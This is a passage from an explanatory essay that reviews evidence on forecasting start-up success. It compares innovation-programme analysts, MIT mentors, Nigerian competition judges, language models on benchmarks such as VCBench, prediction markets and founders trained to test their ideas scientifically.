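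Åstebro and Koehler also argue that the analysts overestimated the odds. This is less convincing, because the analysts never stated any odds. The researchers built a statistical model of how the analysts graded ideas and treated the chance of getting an A, B or C as the analysts' estimate of the chance of success. An analyst who gives an idea a C may well think it will probably fail. The senior analyst told the researchers that the programme expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed, which was close to the truth.

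Many of the ideas that reached the market lost money. The median return was 26% for those graded A or B, −13% for C and −29% for D. Some inventors went on after the programme had advised them to stop. At least 15 of the 411 graded D or E in the first period must have done so, because their inventions reached the market. Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that 47% of those advised to stop carried on, and that on average they doubled their losses before giving up.

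A discouraging grade could also be self-fulfilling if it leads the inventor to give up. Åstebro and another colleague estimated this effect and found it small.

### Mentors at MIT

The Venture Mentoring Service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology avoids most of that problem, because founders there never learn how many experts liked their idea. When a venture joins, a staff member writes a short, neutral summary and sends it to all the volunteer mentors, mostly experienced founders and executives. Each mentor decides independently whether to offer help, without meeting the founders. On average, 4.5% of them do.

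Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, followed 652 ventures that joined a mentoring program between 2005 and 2012. About 22% eventually had regular sales. Ventures that interested more mentors were slightly more likely to do so: interest from about 2.7% more of the mentors, or one standard deviation, went with an increase in the chance from 22% to 26%. The relationship held even when counting only interested mentors who never met the founders, so it doesn't seem to come from the mentors' help.

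The mentors' interest predicted sales for hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not for consumer products, websites, mobile apps or business software. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, the published version of the study, reports the same split in a sample of 537 ventures. Scott and colleagues suggest that a medical device company usually ends up selling something close to its original idea, while a web company can change its product completely within months. A mentor may therefore have judged a web company's first idea correctly, but the company went on to sell something else.

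Specialist knowledge did not seem to help. In the fields where mentors could forecast success, most of the predictive power came from mentors whose main experience was in another industry. These outsiders weren't necessarily better individual judges. A typical venture had about 110 mentors from other industries and only 30 from its own, and an average of 110 opinions is less noisy than an average of 30.

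Among ventures that went on to raise money from professional investors, the mentors' interest no longer predicted sales. Either the investors had already screened out the weaker ventures or the weaker founders had not asked for money, so the ventures that remained were harder to tell apart.

### Judges in Nigeria

The same difficulty affects a much larger study, McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*. It covers YouWiN!, a business-plan competition that the Nigerian government ran in 2011. Of 23,844 applicants, 6,000 got through a first screening and 4,517 submitted a full plan. The organisers gave 1,200 winners an average of almost US$50,000 each. They chose 480 winners by score and drew the other 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists.

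Twenty trained judges, including business owners and consultants, spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan and scored it out of 100 without knowing who had written it. McKenzie and Sansone compared the scores with the state of about 2,100 firms three years later. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the grants helped firms survive and grow.

The scores did not predict survival, sales or profits in either group. Winners with higher scores employed slightly more people, but the scores explained only about 2% of the variation in employment. The link was no longer statistically significant once McKenzie and Sansone accounted for the larger grants that high scorers received.

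Economists did a little better with a few facts about the founder, such as age, sex and reasoning ability. Their models explained 4% to 13% of the variation in employment, sales and profits among non-winners and 2% to 8% among winners. McKenzie and Sansone then gave three machine-learning methods 566 facts about each applicant, including the founders' own growth projections. On average, these methods did no better than the economists' models. According to a World Bank summary of the study, the score on a single reasoning test often predicted just as well.

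The best models were somewhat more useful for finding the firms that grew fastest. They identified only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, but choosing one firm in ten at random would find 10%. An investor who needs one great success might value that difference.

These results apply only to people who had passed the first screening. About 5.5% of young Nigerians had a university education, compared with 64% of those invited to the training. Education hardly predicted success within that group, but it may still matter for Nigerian founders in general. The judges might also have predicted success better if they had scored all 23,844 applicants.

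### Language models and founders' careers

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of language models on this question, gave nine models the career histories of 9,000 American founders, without names, and asked which would succeed. Success meant that the founder's company was sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or had raised more than $500 million. In the test, 810 founders (9%) had succeeded, compared with a real rate of about 1.9% for companies at this stage. At the real rate, the test would need far more founders to give stable results.

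A higher base rate raises every forecaster's precision, so it isn't fair to compare a model's precision on the test with an investor's in real life. Multiplying the odds at the base rate by a likelihood ratio, as with a founder's earlier record, corrects for this. Here the ratio is how many times more likely the forecaster is to pick a founder who will succeed than one who will fail. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the ratio was 4.15, which gives a precision of 29% at a 9% base rate and 7.4% at a 1.9% base rate.

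The table makes the same correction for several other forecasters. The investors' figures in the second column come from *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same test. The table also includes a rule that needs no AI and picks every founder who has previously sold a company or taken one public. In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) tried this rule on 3,600 of the profiles.

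| Forecaster | Precision at a 9% base rate | Recall | Precision at a 1.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9% | – | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 69% | 2.7% |
| Y Combinator, a start-up programme | 14% | Not known | 3.2% |
| Leading venture capital firms | 23% | Not known | 5.6% |
| The rule about earlier companies | 25% | 8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 16% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 4% | 19% |
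| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 3% | 22% |

GPT-4o did slightly better than the leading venture capital firms, but so did the one-line rule. DeepSeek-V3 was much more precise, but it picked only about 41 founders. About 24 of them had succeeded, and it missed the other 786 successful founders.

The comparison with investors isn't fair to either side. Investors can choose only among the deals they see, and the founder has to accept their money. But they meet the founders and hear the idea, while the models had only a list of jobs and degrees. Investors also help the companies they choose, so some of their precision may come from the help rather than the forecast. The test also seems to leave out companies that did fairly well, such as one sold for $100 million, so successes and failures are easier to tell apart than in practice.

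Later attempts scored only modestly higher. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, researchers had GPT-5.2 write simple rules for picking founders, kept the rules that worked on known cases and reached a precision of 37.5%. Ihlamur tried more than 120 statistical models, the best of which had a precision of 33% on founders outside its training data. Adding a language model's reading of each career made no difference.

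Ihlamur's explanation is that career histories don't contain enough information. Depending on the part of the data, 84% to 92% of the successful founders had never sold a company or taken one public, and their careers looked almost the same as those of founders who failed. If that is right, a more capable model would not help much without information about the idea or the market.

Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026), in *PHBench*, used information about the product instead. They collected 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote for new products, and asked which companies would raise their first large round of venture capital within 18 months. Only 0.78% did. When the best statistical model ranked 13,468 launches outside its training data, five of its top 50 (10%) raised such a round.

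Ihlamur and colleagues had chosen that model from 144 versions by comparing how well they ranked a smaller set of launches. Its ranking score fell from 0.126 on that set to 0.037 on the new launches in the final test. Part of its earlier score was luck, and founders who choose the most promising of several ideas similarly tend to have overestimated it.

Ihlamur and colleagues also gave three of Google's Gemini models 11 facts about each launch, such as the number of votes and the size of the team. All three ranked the launches worse than a simple statistical model did. Their average estimates, between 0.5% and 1.3%, were close to the true rate, but the researchers had given the models that rate.

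In *From Ideas to Actions* (2026), a language model working alone scored only 0.017 above random choice on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. A larger system, which also looked up evidence, scored 0.375 above it. The two systems differed in several ways, so the test can't show whether the evidence caused the higher score.

### When the model already knows the outcome

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, its training cutoff. Most of the companies in VCBench started between 2010 and 2018, and the models' training text probably covered the most successful ones. A model that identifies a founder can reproduce the known outcome instead of forecasting it.

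Chen and colleagues gave models the career histories of 300 successful founders and asked who they were. When the histories included employers and dates, DeepSeek-R1 identified 17% of the founders, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, identified 77%. After the researchers removed those details, the figures fell to 1.3% and 15%. GPT-4o's precision in predicting success was 46% on the fuller histories and 29% on the anonymized ones, and Chen and colleagues suspect that most of the gap came from GPT-4o recognizing founders.

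Even a 1.3% recognition rate could matter for the most cautious models. DeepSeek-V3 picked only 3% of the successful founders, so if it recognised as many as its sister model did, recognition could explain nearly half of its correct picks. The researchers found no founder named in the models' written reasoning, but a model might favour a familiar career without naming anyone.

A model cannot remember an outcome that came after its training cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asked a model with a December 2023 cutoff to recall how listed companies had done in particular quarters, and allowed it to answer "unknown". The model often claimed to remember quarters before the cutoff. In 6,619 cases from after the cutoff, the probability it gave to remembering was always below one in 100,000.

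Recognizing the companies can also distort a comparison between two AI systems. *DIALECTIC* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents evaluate start-ups together. Its developers warn that the simpler system they compared it with may have looked better than it was, because its underlying model could have read about the companies.

### Forecasts made before the outcome

The cleanest test uses ventures whose outcome nobody knows yet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. All 30 had started after the training cutoffs of the models tested. For every pair of projects, each model predicted which would raise more. The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers and asked three investors with business degrees to rank all 30 projects.

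The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, and the best human about 60%. Gemini's predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for the human forecasters. With only 30 projects, random guessing would usually give a correlation between −0.36 and 0.36, so most of the human results are hard to distinguish from guessing, but the model's is not. Csaszar and colleagues tested many models, so part of Gemini's lead over the others may be luck.

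The result is much better than the models' results on founders' careers, but the task was also easier. The models could read the whole pitch, and they only had to predict how much money strangers would pledge within weeks, not whether the companies would deliver their products or survive.

Questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus are also mostly about the near future and have clear rules for deciding the answer. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI programs tied statistically on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. AI has therefore caught up with very good human forecasters on questions that a careful reader of the news can make progress on. This is weaker evidence that AI can match them at forecasting whether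 a start-up will be worth $500 million in ten years, because much of what decides that hasn't happened yet.

Prediction markets, where people bet on an event and the price serves as its odds, have forecast some company milestones well. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets that Google, Ford and a third company ran for their own staff, on questions such as future sales and whether projects would finish on time. In 2015 they reported that the markets' average squared error was up to 25% lower than that of the companies' experts. Google's markets were too optimistic, though less so as traders gained experience. All three companies were large and established, with plenty of past sales and projects to learn from.

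Public bets on rocket flights have no comparably well-known scorecard, and there may be too few risky flights to produce a useful one. Suppose every flight has a 70% chance of success, and one market always says 70% while another always says 80%. The first market would need more than 200 flights to have even a 50% chance of a statistically clear lead in Brier score.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

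Founders can also improve their own judgment. In a randomized trial published in 2020, Arnaldo Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella and their colleagues gave the founders of 116 Italian start-ups ten training sessions on getting feedback from customers. They taught half of the founders to work like scientists. These founders wrote down why they expected their idea to succeed, turned the reasons into predictions that could prove false, and tested them before deciding what to do.

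Over about a year, the founders with the extra training earned more revenue on average and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but they were no more likely to give up in the early stages. Few start-ups earn much in their first year, so a handful of firms can determine the average.

A larger study in 2024 combined four trials covering 759 firms. This time the trained founders were more likely to abandon their idea, and they tended to make one or two major changes of direction rather than none or many.

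It can be good for more founders to quit. Suppose 10 of 100 founders have sound ideas, and testing persuades 20% of them to quit, along with 80% of the rest. That leaves 8 founders with sound ideas and 18 with unsound ones, so the success rate among those who continue rises from 10% to 31%. But two founders have dropped sound ideas, which matters most if either idea would have become a company like SpaceX.

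The trials show that founders can learn to make better decisions. They are weaker evidence that founders can learn to state accurate odds.

### Ventures with no precedent

All these forecasters rely in some way on past cases, so they do worst when there are few. Åstebro and Koehler separated out 201 ideas from the Canadian programme that were risky to develop or whose demand was hard to predict. Only about 4% of them reached the market, compared with 15% of the other 358. Åstebro and Koehler estimate that the analysts were about a third worse at telling successes from failures among the uncertain ideas than among the others. The analysts had also lowered their expectations for the uncertain ideas, but not by enough.

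The MIT mentors forecast well for hardware and medical devices, but that success may not extend to a rocket company. Scott and colleagues point out that few of the technologies in their sample were radical, and they expect much more uncertainty about the rare ones that create a new industry.

Forecasts based on the founder have a different weakness. Ihlamur's rule takes no account of what the founder is trying to build, so it would have picked Musk in 2002 even if he had been starting another payments company.

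Language models could in principle consider the idea itself, but they are hard to test on unprecedented ventures from the past, because a description detailed enough to forecast from would reveal the company. In one of Chen and colleagues' early experiments, OpenAI's o3 model searched the web and identified a founder in under two minutes from an unusual earlier success in a career history, even though the names of the person and the companies had been removed. A model would recognize SpaceX even more easily from a description of a private rocket company founded in 2002 by someone who had just made a fortune from online payments.

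That leaves forecasts about ventures whose outcomes are still open, which can take years to score. Csaszar and colleagues had to wait only until the Kickstarter projects they studied closed. But if someone asks a language model today for the odds that a fusion company will become profitable, it might take 20 years to score the answer, and that would be only one result.
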